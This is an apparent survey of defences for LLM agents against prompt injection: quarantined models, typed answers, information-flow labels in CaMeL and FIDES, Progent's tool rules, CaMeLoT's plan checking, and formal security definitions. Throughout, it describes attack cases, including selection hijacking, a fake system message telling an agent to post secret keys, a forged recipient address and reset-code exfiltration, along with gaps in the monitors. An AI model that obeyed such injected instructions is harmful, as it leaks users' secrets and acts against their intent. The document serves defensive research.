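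The shopping agent looks for a product that matches a request. Its quarantined model gives each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The two scores have 121 possible combinations, or 6.9 bits per review. The privileged model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email, and its privileged model receives only a list of time slots the other person suggested.

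Fixing software bugs was the hardest task to fit into this form. The quarantined model reads the bug report and returns the category of bug, the numbers of suspicious files and lines, and the likely difficulty of the repair. Another model uses this information and a clean copy of the code to write three repair plans. It can write them as free text because it never reads the bug report. A quarantined judge, which may read the report, then returns only the number of the best plan.

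| Agent | Utility, undefended | Utility, restricted types | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, restricted types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents lost no performance, because scores and time slots contain nearly everything those tasks need. The bug-fixing agent failed much more often, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to losing the explanations in the bug reports. They also needed considerable testing to find a good set of fields for that agent.

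The zeros cover only attacks that try to give the agent a new task. Jacob and colleagues exclude attempts to mislead it with false information. For example, a hostile review can still make the quarantined model return a score of zero for a good product. The median limits the damage from one such review but not from many.

### Typed answers on the web

A web agent has to look at a page to use it, and the page mixes the site's own buttons with text from strangers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) replaces the strangers' text with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page. The agent can then ask a quarantined model any question about the text behind a placeholder, but it must choose the answer's type: a boolean, a number, a date or an option from a list.

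The researchers tested this design with three models on ten invented websites. Half of the 100 tasks required information from untrusted parts of the page. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did when they could see everything. None of the attacks from WASP, a benchmark for web agents, succeeded, even after the researchers strengthened them.

The agents also completed most of 41 tasks on GitLab, a site for software projects, but failed when a task needed free text. For instance, they could not say what new feature a user had requested. When the researchers let the quarantined model return text that a user had approved, the agents completed as many tasks as undefended agents did, but security then depended on the user noticing an injection.

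An attacker can get the quarantined model to return an answer that has the right type but is false. Nikolić and colleagues describe *selection hijacking*, in which the agent has to find one item among several and the attacker writes an item that the quarantined model mistakes for the right one. The agent then acts on the attacker's item. They suggest asking about all the candidates and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering.

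The guarantee also requires someone to label every untrusted part of the page correctly. A site's owner can do this with rules, and 15 to 30 were enough for each of the three real sites the researchers labelled by hand. They also had a language model infer the labels from the page's structure, with all the text removed so that an attacker could not influence it. The model failed to mask some untrusted elements, which made up 5.8% of the results on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab, but it missed none on Reddit. Any missed element lets free text reach the planning model.

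### Letting answers change the plan

*Trident* applies typed answers to tasks in which the agent must revise its plan as it learns more. Its benchmark, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them part of the plan depends on untrusted content. In one example, the user asks the agent to do whatever the caterer's email requests. CaMeL, whose privileged model writes a complete program before anything reads the email, completed fewer than 10% of these tasks under attack. Trident completed 54% to 74%, depending on the model.

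The planner received almost none of the attackers' text. An undefended agent typically received about 90% of each injection, which was 428 characters long. No planner in Trident received a piece longer than 46 characters, and every piece of 24 characters or more also appeared in a run without an attack or in the planner's own output.

Between 3% and 5% of attacks succeeded when every action Trident submitted to the user was approved automatically. None succeeded when a simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. With real users, the success rate would probably fall in between.

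The bit budgets contributed nothing to these results, because the researchers set them too high to stop anything. A typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals of success or failure. Even 24 bits in total allow almost 17 million different traces, so a budget large enough for useful work does little to rule out a harmful one. *Trident* credits the low attack rates to the closed variables, the user's review and a policy that limits which calls the monitor accepts. For example, the policy blocks a payment to an account number taken from an email, because the number must come from the company's records.

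### Six design patterns

The dual-LLM pattern is one of six that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Willison advises developers to assume that anyone who can get text into a model's input controls everything the model outputs, including its tool calls. The patterns differ in what untrusted input can still influence.

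| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted content can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks a predefined action and never receives the result | None of the agent's actions |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls, then reads the results as it carries them out | The arguments of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value | How the agent treats that document |
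| Dual LLM | The planning model handles closed variables | The contents of the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The values in the program, and any branch that depends on them |
| Context-minimisation | The model turns a user's prompt into a query, and the system deletes the prompt before the model answers | The query, if the prompt is hostile, and the answer, if the results are |

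Plan-then-execute protects an agent more when the plan is more specific. If Alice asks her agent to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry can change the body of the email, but not the recipient. An agent that tidies files might commit only to two general commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection could then make the agent find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive without using any command outside the plan.

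Map-reduce gives an attacker fewer options. To collect this month's invoices, the agent runs a separate model on each file to check whether it is an invoice. An injection in a file can make the model accept that file, but the attacker could have achieved the same result by writing a real invoice, and the injection can't affect the answers about other files. The model that later emails the invoices to the accounting department must not read them, or an injection could reach it too.

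Code-then-execute, the pattern behind CaMeL, replaces the list of calls with a program. The program can include conditions and loops, and ordinary software can analyse how data moves through it. An injected calendar entry can still change the content of the email to Alice's boss. Context-minimisation deals mainly with a hostile user, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search, and the customer's wording is no longer in its context when it writes the offer.

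Researchers disagree about how often a fixed plan limits an agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email and calendar assistant should let untrusted data determine its choice of actions, so they expect fixed plans to reduce usefulness only slightly in most uses. *Trident* argues instead that an agent is most useful when its next step depends on what it has just read. Costa and colleagues classed only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as data dependent, while nearly all of ReplanInject's tasks are data dependent by design. Neither benchmark measures what people actually ask their agents to do. If Alice tells her agent to follow the instructions in an email, no policy can always distinguish the instructions she wants followed from an attacker's.

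## Labels that track where data came from

The dual-LLM pattern stops a stranger's email from adding a tool call, but the email can still change what a planned call contains or who receives it. To catch such a change, the monitor needs a record of where each value came from, which *information-flow control* provides. Ordinary code labels data as it enters the system, works out the labels of anything derived from it, and checks the labels before each tool call. The model doesn't set the labels, so an injection that fools the model cannot change them.

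### Confidentiality and integrity

A *confidentiality* label records who may see a value, and an *integrity* label records whether an outsider may have influenced it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) connects these labels to classical models of computer security. Under the Bell–LaPadula model, sensitive data must not reach anyone without permission to receive it. Under the Biba model, untrustworthy data must not influence an action that requires trustworthy input.

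In the simplest version, which Costa and colleagues set out for agents, each kind of label has two levels. Data is public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high), and it is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to", and the permitted directions are L ⊑ H and T ⊑ U. Public data may go to a place meant for secrets, but a secret may not go to a public place. A tool that accepts untrusted input will also take trusted input, while a tool that requires trusted input must refuse the rest. The two kinds of label are independent, which gives four combinations:

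| | Trusted | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Alice's request | A stranger's email |
| Secret | Alice's account number | Text that draws on both the number and the email |

When a program combines two values, the result gets the *join* of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that both inputs may flow to. Joining public with secret gives secret, and joining trusted with untrusted gives untrusted. Labels ordered this way form a *lattice*.

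A label can also name people. If a confidentiality label is the set of people who may read a value, the join is the intersection of the sets, because only someone who may read both inputs may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, anything it writes has the label

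{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out. Integrity labels can name the people who may have written a value, in which case the join is the union, since anyone who could change an input could change the result.

A language model mixes everything it reads, so code outside the model can't tell which input produced which word. Costa and colleagues therefore label the model's output with the join of its inputs' labels. This is conservative, because a summary counts as untrusted if the attacker's email was in the context, even if the summary ignores the email.

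### Alice's account number

Suppose Alice's agent has looked up her account number and then reads an email asking for a reply that includes the number. The agent uses a single model, and ordinary code keeps a label for the model's whole context.

1. Alice's request is trusted and public, so the context starts at (T, L).
2. The account number is trusted and secret. The context becomes (T, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (T, H).
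3. The email is untrusted and public. The context becomes (T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H).
4. The model follows the injection and outputs a call that emails the number to the attacker. The call and its arguments get the label (U, H).
5. The monitor refuses the call.

The call breaks two rules that Costa and colleagues treat as fundamental. The integrity rule permits a consequential call only if the call's label is trusted. The confidentiality rule permits a call to send information only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read that information.

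Each rule is useful on its own. With only the confidentiality rule, an injection can still trigger calls, but those calls can't send data to anyone the labels exclude. With only the integrity rule, Alice can have her agent send the number to her landlord before it has read anything untrusted, on the assumption that she meant to release it. Security researchers call this *robust declassification*, because an outsider cannot trigger the release.

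Labels also stop the leak in Dongol's example, where a quarantined model quotes Alice's private notes in a reply to the attacker. When the interpreter tags the notes as private, any answer based on them is private too, whatever the model writes. These labels don't prevent every leak, since an observer can learn private information from which branch a plan takes.

### CaMeL

CaMeL adds labels of this kind to the dual-LLM pattern. Its privileged model writes the plan in a restricted version of Python that excludes constructs such as arbitrary `while` loops. The designers chose Python because language models already write it well, according to *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025).

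A purpose-built interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls, and attaches tags, called *capabilities*, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tag. *Sources* records where a value came from, and *Readers* records who may have it. When the program derives one value from another, the interpreter keeps track of the connection.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function written for that tool. The function receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. For example, the policy for changing a password allows the call only if the new password comes from a trusted source. When a proposed data flow violates a policy, CaMeL can ask the user to confirm it, as *PolicySniff* (2026) notes.

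### Bob's address

Nikolaou and colleagues use a three-line plan to show how a wrong recipient gets into an otherwise correct program. The agent has to find Bob's email address in a team channel and send him a message about a meeting. In slightly simplified form, the privileged model writes:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant("Find Bob's address in: " + messages)
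send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An attacker who can post in the channel writes that Bob has a new address. The quarantined model believes it and returns the attacker's address. The planned call would now send the message to the wrong person. The labels develop as follows:

| Step | Value | Where it came from | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the channel | `messages` | Whoever posts in the channel | Untrusted |
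| Extract the address | `email` | The quarantined model, from `messages` | Untrusted |
| Send the message | The text "Meeting at 3pm" | The plan | Trusted |
| Send the message | The recipient, `email` | The quarantined model | Untrusted |

Under a policy that requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter refuses the last call because the recipient is untrusted. The message text is acceptable, but a single label for the whole call would not have distinguished it from the recipient.

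The interpreter would also refuse if nobody had tampered with the channel and the address really were Bob's. A label depends on where a value came from, so a correct address from an untrusted source has the same label as a forged one. Someone has to make an exception through *endorsement*, an explicit decision to treat an untrusted value as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for describing agents, has an `endorse` operation for this. Willison explains that, in practice, the policy could accept addresses the user already trusts and require confirmation for any others.

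Even with a list of known addresses, an attacker can substitute one acquaintance for another. As *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out, a policy can use the Readers tag to avoid sending a confidential document to someone who has no right to read it, even if the address came from an injection. A meeting invitation that anyone may read would still reach the wrong acquaintance.

### FIDES

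CaMeL's planner finishes before the system reads any untrusted data. FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, calls the planner again after every tool result, as an ordinary agent does, and keeps one label covering everything in the planner's context. A single untrusted email would make the whole context untrusted and block consequential tool calls for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by hiding from the planner any data that would make the label more restrictive.

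When a tool returns a result, ordinary code compares the label of each part with the label of the context. If the part may flow to the context, the planner receives it directly. Otherwise the code stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the name. An email might therefore arrive with its date visible and its subject and body replaced by variable names. The planner can do three things with a variable:

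- It can pass the variable to a tool. The choice of tool then stays trusted, although the argument is untrusted. A policy for sending a message can require a trusted recipient and accept an untrusted text.
- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents. The answer goes into a new variable.
- It can inspect the variable, which puts the contents into the context and raises the context's label.

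FIDES can also add the type of an answer to its label. A yes-or-no answer ranks below a choice from a list, which ranks below free text. Suppose Alice asks her agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model outputs yes or no for whether there is a request, and the planner inspects that answer, which is untrusted but carries only one bit. A policy can permit the calendar call after an untrusted yes or no but refuse it after untrusted free text. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them.

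Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with attacks that named the available tools. By their manual count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. With its policies switched off, FIDES had 21 successful injections, because the planner sometimes inspected hostile text and then followed the instructions in it. No injection succeeded with the policies on.

Attacks also stopped succeeding against the ordinary agent once it had labels and policies, but its utility on workspace tasks fell from 75% to 37%. FIDES scored 59% on the same tasks. Most of the security therefore comes from the policy checks, while the variables recover some of the utility lost to those checks.

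The zero also depends partly on how the researchers assigned the first labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a developer with a real mailbox has no such list of attacks. The choice of labels matters in one banking task, where the user wants a new password if any recent transaction looks suspicious. The planner could read the amounts and dates, which had trusted labels, while the description of one transaction stayed in a variable. It classified a large amount as suspicious and changed the password, which the policy allowed. But anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so I doubt that the field should be labeled trusted.

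### Planning once or at every step

| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| When the planner runs | Once, before any tool call | After every tool result |
| What the planner reads | The user's request | The request and any results that would not raise the context's label, plus variables it chooses to inspect |
| What the labels cover | Each value in the program | The planner's context as a whole, and each variable |
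| How the monitor decides | A Python function for each tool | Rules that compare labels |

A FIDES planner can adapt to what it finds, but if it inspects something untrusted, the label on its context restricts everything it does next. Microsoft, which has included FIDES in its Agent Framework as an experimental feature, illustrates this in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. In the example, the developer has switched off the automatic hiding of untrusted text, so the model reads a public bug report containing a fake system message with instructions to open a file of passwords and keys and post the contents as a comment.

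The agent may open the file, but this makes its context private as well as untrusted. Its next call, to post the comment, fails because that tool accepts only public data. If the fake message had told the agent to overwrite a file instead, that call would also have failed, because the file-writing tool does not accept untrusted input. Neither block depends on the model recognising the attack. However, the agent now cannot post even a harmless thank-you, because the label covers the whole context. Microsoft lists this among the feature's limitations. Another is that the framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets one label creates a security gap without any warning.

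CaMeL's labels on individual values are more precise, and its policies can express conditions that a comparison of labels cannot. Girrens and Wang see a drawback in that the guarantee holds only if someone has written every tool's policy correctly and completely, whereas a lattice applies one rule from end to end. Their system writes a full plan before any tool runs and puts lattice labels on all the data in the plan.

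### Progent's rules on tools and arguments

Labels require changes throughout an agent because every tool result needs one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that needs no labels and sits between an existing agent and its tools. The monitor checks each tool call against a list of rules about the tool's name and arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages to only one recipient. Rules that forbid calls take precedence over rules that allow them, and the monitor blocks any call that matches no rule. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message and can continue with the task.

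A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted. In the researchers' main example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email, so the first rules permit only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to the user's Slack account. The agent needs more tools for this, so the model proposes rules that allow them. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. The agent then reads a recent message containing an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending email, so the monitor blocks the call.

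The model that updates the rules reads untrusted content, so an injection could persuade it to add a permission. Progent guards against this with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that the rules *P* allow. The system applies new rules *P′* automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that every call allowed by the new rules was already allowed by the old ones. Any other update needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting property *monotonic confinement*: between approvals, the set of permitted calls can shrink but never grow.

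On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers had the system approve every expansion to imitate a careless user. The initial rules accounted for most of the reduction, since freezing them for the whole run gave a rate of 2.5%. With a person reviewing the rules, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would not have been asked often. On ASB, another benchmark for agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

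*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the guarantee is only as good as the rules, and that hostile tool results may trigger an update that relaxes those rules. The solver resolves the second problem only if whoever approves expansions does so carefully.

Narrowing the rules can also do harm. If the attacker could tamper with the result that contains the user's Slack name, the model might narrow the rule to allow messages only to the attacker's account. The solver would accept this because the earlier rule allowed messages to anyone. Progent restricts which calls the agent can make but doesn't record where the restriction came from, so labels would still add that information.

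### CaMeLoT's check of the whole plan

CaMeL checks a tool call against its policy only when the program reaches that call. In Bob's case, the agent reads the channel and pays for a call to the quarantined model before the interpreter refuses to send the message. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check the plan before any of it runs.

CaMeLoT converts the program into a *finite-state machine*, a diagram of the points the program can reach and the steps between them. It marks each point with the tool that the program calls there and the origin of each argument. Origins have an order, from trusted text in the plan, through the user's input and untrusted tool results, to answers from the quarantined model. A derived value takes the worst origin among its inputs. A *model checker*, a program that searches every path through such a machine, then tests the plan against rules in temporal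 logic. The rule for Bob's message is:

**AG**(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

**A** means "on all paths" and **G** means "at every point". The rule is that whenever the agent sends a direct message, the recipient must come from a trusted source. The checker finds a path on which the plan breaks this rule and returns that path as a counterexample. CaMeLoT describes the problem to the privileged model, which tries to write a better plan.

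Temporal logic can also state duties that no check of a single call can enforce. For an agent that helps a company's security team, one rule is:

**AG**(call_create_incident_ticket ⇒ **AF**(call_resolve_incident ∨ call_escalate_to_ir_team))

**F** means "eventually". Whenever the agent opens a ticket for an incident, it must later resolve the incident or pass it to the response team, whichever path the plan takes. CaMeL would allow a plan that opens a ticket and then abandons it, because each call is acceptable on its own.

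Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo in this form. The other six depend on facts known only during the run, such as who can access a file at that moment. The researchers then ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. In 22 cases, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under either system. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, allowing 42 plans and blocking 17. These runs contained no injections, so they don't measure how well either system resists an attack.

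In a separate test, the researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for the security team's agent, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had designed most of the rules to be ones CaMeL could not enforce, so the result shows what temporal rules can express but is little evidence of how often such plans occur.

CaMeLoT ignores the conditions on branches and allows for any number of passes through a loop, so it analyzes some paths that the program could never take and may reject a safe plan. It also keeps CaMeL's checks in place during the run, because without them a plan that passed in advance could still send a document to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

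Researchers disagree about whether to let the planner try again after the checker rejects a plan. CaMeLoT uses the counterexample as feedback for another attempt, and at that stage the planner hasn't read any untrusted content. Girrens and Wang stop after one rejection because they worry that a planner could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it. The danger seems greatest where the rules have gaps, because a correct and complete set of rules would reject every unsafe plan.

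### Context-to-Execution Integrity

A label that records only where a value's characters came from can miss an attacker's influence. Suppose an agent picks a file-writing tool from a trusted list, but does so because of an instruction in a stranger's bug report. The tool's name comes from a trusted source, but the choice of tool doesn't. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, calls the general problem *authority laundering*, in which something that should serve only as evidence gains the power to select, approve or trigger an action.

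*Context-to-Execution Integrity* requires separate authority for three parts of an action:

- **Its fields**, such as the tool, the recipient or the file path. Each needs a trusted source or a specific exception.
- **Its effect**, when an argument contains something the tool will interpret, such as a database command or a change to a program. A trusted checker must have approved the exact effect.
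- **The call itself**. Permission to write to a file doesn't include permission to write to it now, or a second time.

All three must refer to the same action, so that the agent cannot reuse an approval for something else. Let *W* be material that an attacker can write and *X* a field that controls an action. The rule for fields is

*W* ↛ *X* unless *W* → *D* → *X*

where *D* is a *typed release*, a narrow form of endorsement that is valid for one field only. An error log may name the file that caused a test to fail. Trusted code can check that the path is valid and release it for use as the file path, but the log still can't choose the tool or mark a change as approved. The agent may quote the log in a comment, and if another agent later reads the comment, the quotation counts as untrusted again.

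*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses a confusingly similar name for the broader goal of making an agent's actions reflect what the user intended. That goal includes protection against malicious tools and manipulated judgements. Santos-Grueiro aims only to ensure that every action has the necessary authority, and an authorised action can still be a mistake.

In 400 test runs with coding agents, no action ran without authorisation for its fields, effect and timing. The agents completed the task safely in 231 runs. Another 73 failed because the system could not parse the model's output, and 61 because the proposed change was not authorised. In the remaining 35, the agent made an authorised change that did not complete the task. The guarantee assumes that every route to a tool passes through the monitor, that the policy classifies each field correctly, and that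 the record of influences is complete. The last assumption is hard to verify for a commercial model accessed through an interface, because the developer controls what the model receives but cannot inspect how it reaches its answer.

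## What a security guarantee for an agent says

To prove that no email can make Alice's agent leak private data, a researcher first has to define a leak. This is hard because a useful agent reveals some private data on purpose and lets strangers' messages affect what it does. Researchers use several definitions, and even a very small agent can leak private data under one but not another.

Dongol compares them on two versions of an assistant that answers email. In *Meeting Reply*, Alice has authorised the assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who isn't asking for a meeting writes "send your calendar", and the model follows the instruction. In *Reset Code*, the assistant also holds a private reset code from another task. The attacker writes an email instructing the assistant to include the code in its reply, and the model does so.

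An agent's model can obey an injected instruction without the attacker gaining anything. In Meeting Reply, an ordinary meeting request would have produced the same calendar. The attack on the other assistant produces the reset code, which no ordinary request does. If an agent were defined as insecure whenever its model obeys an injected instruction, both assistants would fail.

### Noninterference

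The strictest definition, *noninterference*, goes back to Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). SRI, where the theory began, explains that one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second part later sees. For an agent, this means that what the attacker sees does not depend on Alice's secrets. If the attacker sends the same emails in two runs but the secrets differ, the attacker must see the same messages in both.

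Meeting Reply fails the definition because, if Alice is free on Monday in one run and on Tuesday in the other, the attacker receives two different calendars. The assistant would fail even without an attack, since an honest meeting request has the same effect. Reset Code also fails, so the definition cannot distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one.

Noninterference has worked well for military systems with several levels of classification, according to SRI. It also suits an agent whose plan sends nothing out, such as one that only summarises Alice's email for her, but an assistant that has to disclose information cannot satisfy it.

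### Release policies

*Declassification* relaxes noninterference by letting the agent reveal what a policy permits. In one version, *delimited release*, two runs have to look alike only if everything the policy releases is the same in both.

Suppose Alice's policy allows the agent to reveal the calendar. Meeting Reply now passes, because two runs with the same calendar produce the same reply. Reset Code fails, because its reply changes with the code even when the calendar stays the same. But someone has to write such a policy for every task, and Reset Code would pass under a careless policy that also allowed the agent to reveal the code. Dongol also says that a policy describes what the agent may reveal, while the question about prompt injection is what the attack adds.

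Robust declassification forbids outsiders from triggering a release. The assistant in Meeting Reply violates this rule even without an injection, because an outsider's email is supposed to trigger the release. It satisfies the rule only if someone endorses the test that decides whether an email is a meeting request.

### Explicit secrecy

Many practical tools track only where data is copied, a technique called *taint tracking*. *We are Family*, by Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, places it at the opposite end of a range from full information-flow control, which also tracks how data affects the order in which a program does things. *Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, notes that the policy taint trackers enforce had remained largely unexplored, even though many were in use, and proposes *explicit secrecy* as a definition of that policy.

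Explicit secrecy covers *explicit flows*, in which a program copies a secret or computes a new value from it. It ignores *implicit flows*, in which the secret only determines which branch the program takes. Meeting Reply and Reset Code both violate explicit secrecy, because each reply contains a copied secret and the definition permits no releases. In *Tagged Branch*, another of Dongol's cases, the agent sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on Alice's notes. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy because neither digit is a copy of anything secret, even though the attacker learns something about the notes.

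This matters for FIDES, the agent that keeps one label on its planner's whole context. The agent's confidentiality guarantee is a form of explicit secrecy, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) note in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*.

### Relative security

Dongol's own definition, *relative security*, needs no release policy. It compares the agent with a *reference agent*, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but has a model that never follows instructions in untrusted content. The agent is secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

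The idea comes from research on processors. To save time, a processor may start on instructions before determining whether the program will need them, and the Spectre attack exploited this *speculative execution* to extract secrets. A program is relatively secure if speculation leaks nothing that the program would not also leak when it runs in order. The version for agents replaces speculation with obeying an injection.

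The formal definition starts with a leak between two runs, *t*₁ and *t*₂:

leak(*t*₁, *t*₂, *σ*₁, *σ*₂) ≜ Sec(*t*₁) = *σ*₁ ∧ Sec(*t*₂) = *σ*₂ ∧ Act(*t*₁) = Act(*t*₂) ∧ Obs(*t*₁) ≠ Obs(*t*₂)

The agent O is relatively secure with respect to the reference V if

∀ *t*₁, *t*₂ ∈ Runs(O), *σ*₁, *σ*₂: leak(*t*₁, *t*₂, *σ*₁, *σ*₂) ⟹ ∃ *v*₁, *v*₂ ∈ Runs(V): leak(*v*₁, *v*₂, *σ*₁, *σ*₂) ∧ corr(*v*₁[0], *t*₁[0]) ∧ corr(*v*₂[0], *t*₂[0])

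| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| O | The real agent with its monitor; its model may obey the attacker |
| V | The reference agent with the same monitor |
| Runs(O), Runs(V) | The finished runs of each agent |
| *σ*₁, *σ*₂ | Two lists of secrets, such as two calendars |
| Sec(*t*) | The secrets that run *t* reads from trusted sources |
| Act(*t*) | What the attacker does in run *t*, which is to supply the untrusted content |
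| Obs(*t*) | What the attacker sees in run *t* |
| *t*[0] | The state in which run *t* starts |
| corr | Holds for two starting states with the same memory and the same trusted inputs |
| ∀, ∃, ∧, ⟹ | For every; there exist; and; implies |

If the attacker sends the same emails in any two runs of the real agent but sees different results, there must be two runs of the reference agent that the attacker can also tell apart, each starting with the same private data as the corresponding real run. The two reference runs must receive the same emails as each other, but these may differ from the emails in the real runs.

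This freedom to change the emails makes Meeting Reply secure. When the real agent reads "send your calendar", it sends Monday's calendar in one run and Tuesday's in the other. The reference agent would ignore that email, but it would answer a genuine meeting request, and its two answers would differ in the same way. If the two runs of Reset Code have the same calendar but different codes, the real agent's replies differ. The reference agent's two runs always look alike, because no email can make it reveal the code. The real agent therefore leaks information that the reference agent does not.

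| Definition | What the agent may reveal | Meeting Reply | Reset Code | Tagged Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Nothing | Insecure | Insecure | Insecure |
| Delimited release | Whatever the task's policy names | Secure if the policy names the calendar | Insecure, unless the policy is too loose | Insecure, unless the policy is too loose |
| Robust declassification | Whatever the policy names, if no outsider can steer the release | Insecure, unless someone endorses the test | Insecure | Insecure, unless someone endorses the test |
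| Explicit secrecy | No copied secrets | Insecure | Insecure | Secure |
| Relative security | Whatever the reference agent reveals | Secure | Insecure | Insecure |

### The guessing example

Relative security concerns which secrets an attacker can tell apart, and Dongol warns that it does not limit how much the attacker learns at once. For example, suppose an agent holds a secret code *s*. Its plan is to read one guess *g* from a stranger and reply only whether *g* = *s*, but an injection makes the real agent send the whole code instead.

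This agent is relatively secure under the definition. An attacker can distinguish the codes 4417 and 9026 from the real agent's messages, but can also do so from the reference agent's replies by guessing 4417, because the answer is yes for one code and no for the other. The same is true of every pair of codes, since the definition lets the attacker choose a new guess for each pair. Yet a wrong guess rules out only one of the 10,000 four-digit codes, while the injection reveals the right code immediately.

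*Uniform relative security* closes this gap. It requires a function *α*, fixed in advance, that turns the attacker's emails to the real agent into emails for the reference agent. Because *α* cannot depend on the secrets, it must use a single guess *g′*. The reference agent then gives the same reply for any two codes other than *g′*, but the real agent's replies still differ, so the real agent fails the test. Meeting Reply passes this stricter test too, because *α* can always replace the injection with an ordinary meeting request.

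Neither version limits what the plan itself reveals. PlanTERS sets that limit with a *disclosure bound*, *δ*, a function that picks out the part of the secrets the agent may reveal. For the email assistant, *δ*(calendar, code) = calendar. The reference agent satisfies the bound if any two runs with the same emails and the same calendar look alike to the attacker. Dongol proves that if the reference agent satisfies the bound and the real agent is relatively secure, the real agent also satisfies the bound.

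This again requires a release policy, since someone has to write *δ*. But that policy is easier to check than an ordinary one, because it only has to be checked for an agent that never obeys an injection.

### Twenty-five small agents

Dongol used PlanTERS to judge 25 agents, each only a few steps long and built to isolate one question. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on a further condition, such as whether the attacker can see refused requests.

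Several cases show what counts as intended disclosure. In *Confirmation Reply*, the plan sends the calendar only to someone who repeats the request, and an injection obtains it without a genuine second request. The agent still counts as secure because the attacker could have repeated the request. In *Status Page*, a certain email makes the plan post a secret report on a public page, while an injection makes the agent send the same report directly to the attacker. This agent is also secure, because the definition compares only what the attacker can learn, regardless of which tool reveals it.

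Dongol checked all the verdicts in Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The theory and cases take about 31,600 lines. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped generate the theorems and proofs. Isabelle can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions but not that those definitions match the paper's, so Dongol also compared each definition and theorem in the paper with its Isabelle counterpart.

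To prove an agent secure, one shows how to match its runs with runs of the reference agent. An existing method from processor research moves the matched runs forward together, which doesn't work for Meeting Reply. There the injected message goes out as soon as the agent has read the email, before the reference agent reaches the step that sends the calendar. Dongol's *block simulation* therefore lets one step of the real agent match several steps of the reference agent, or none.

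To prove an agent insecure, someone has to find two secrets and one attacker's email for which the real agent sends different messages depending on which secret it holds. They also have to show that the reference agent could never distinguish the two secrets. A developer can use the same secrets and email to test a real system.

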